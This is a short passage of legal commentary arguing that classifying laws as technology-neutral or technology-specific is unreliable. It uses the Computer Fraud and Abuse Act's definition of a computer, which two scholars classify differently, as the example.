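The labels "neutral" and "specific" are also unreliable. Ohm considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's definition of a computer broadly neutral, even though it lists several kinds of device. A federal court has read the definition to cover mobile phones and iPods. But Dickinson uses the same Act as a case study in the dangers of technology-specific lawmaking. A researcher counting the successes of each kind of drafting would first have to decide how to classify the Act.
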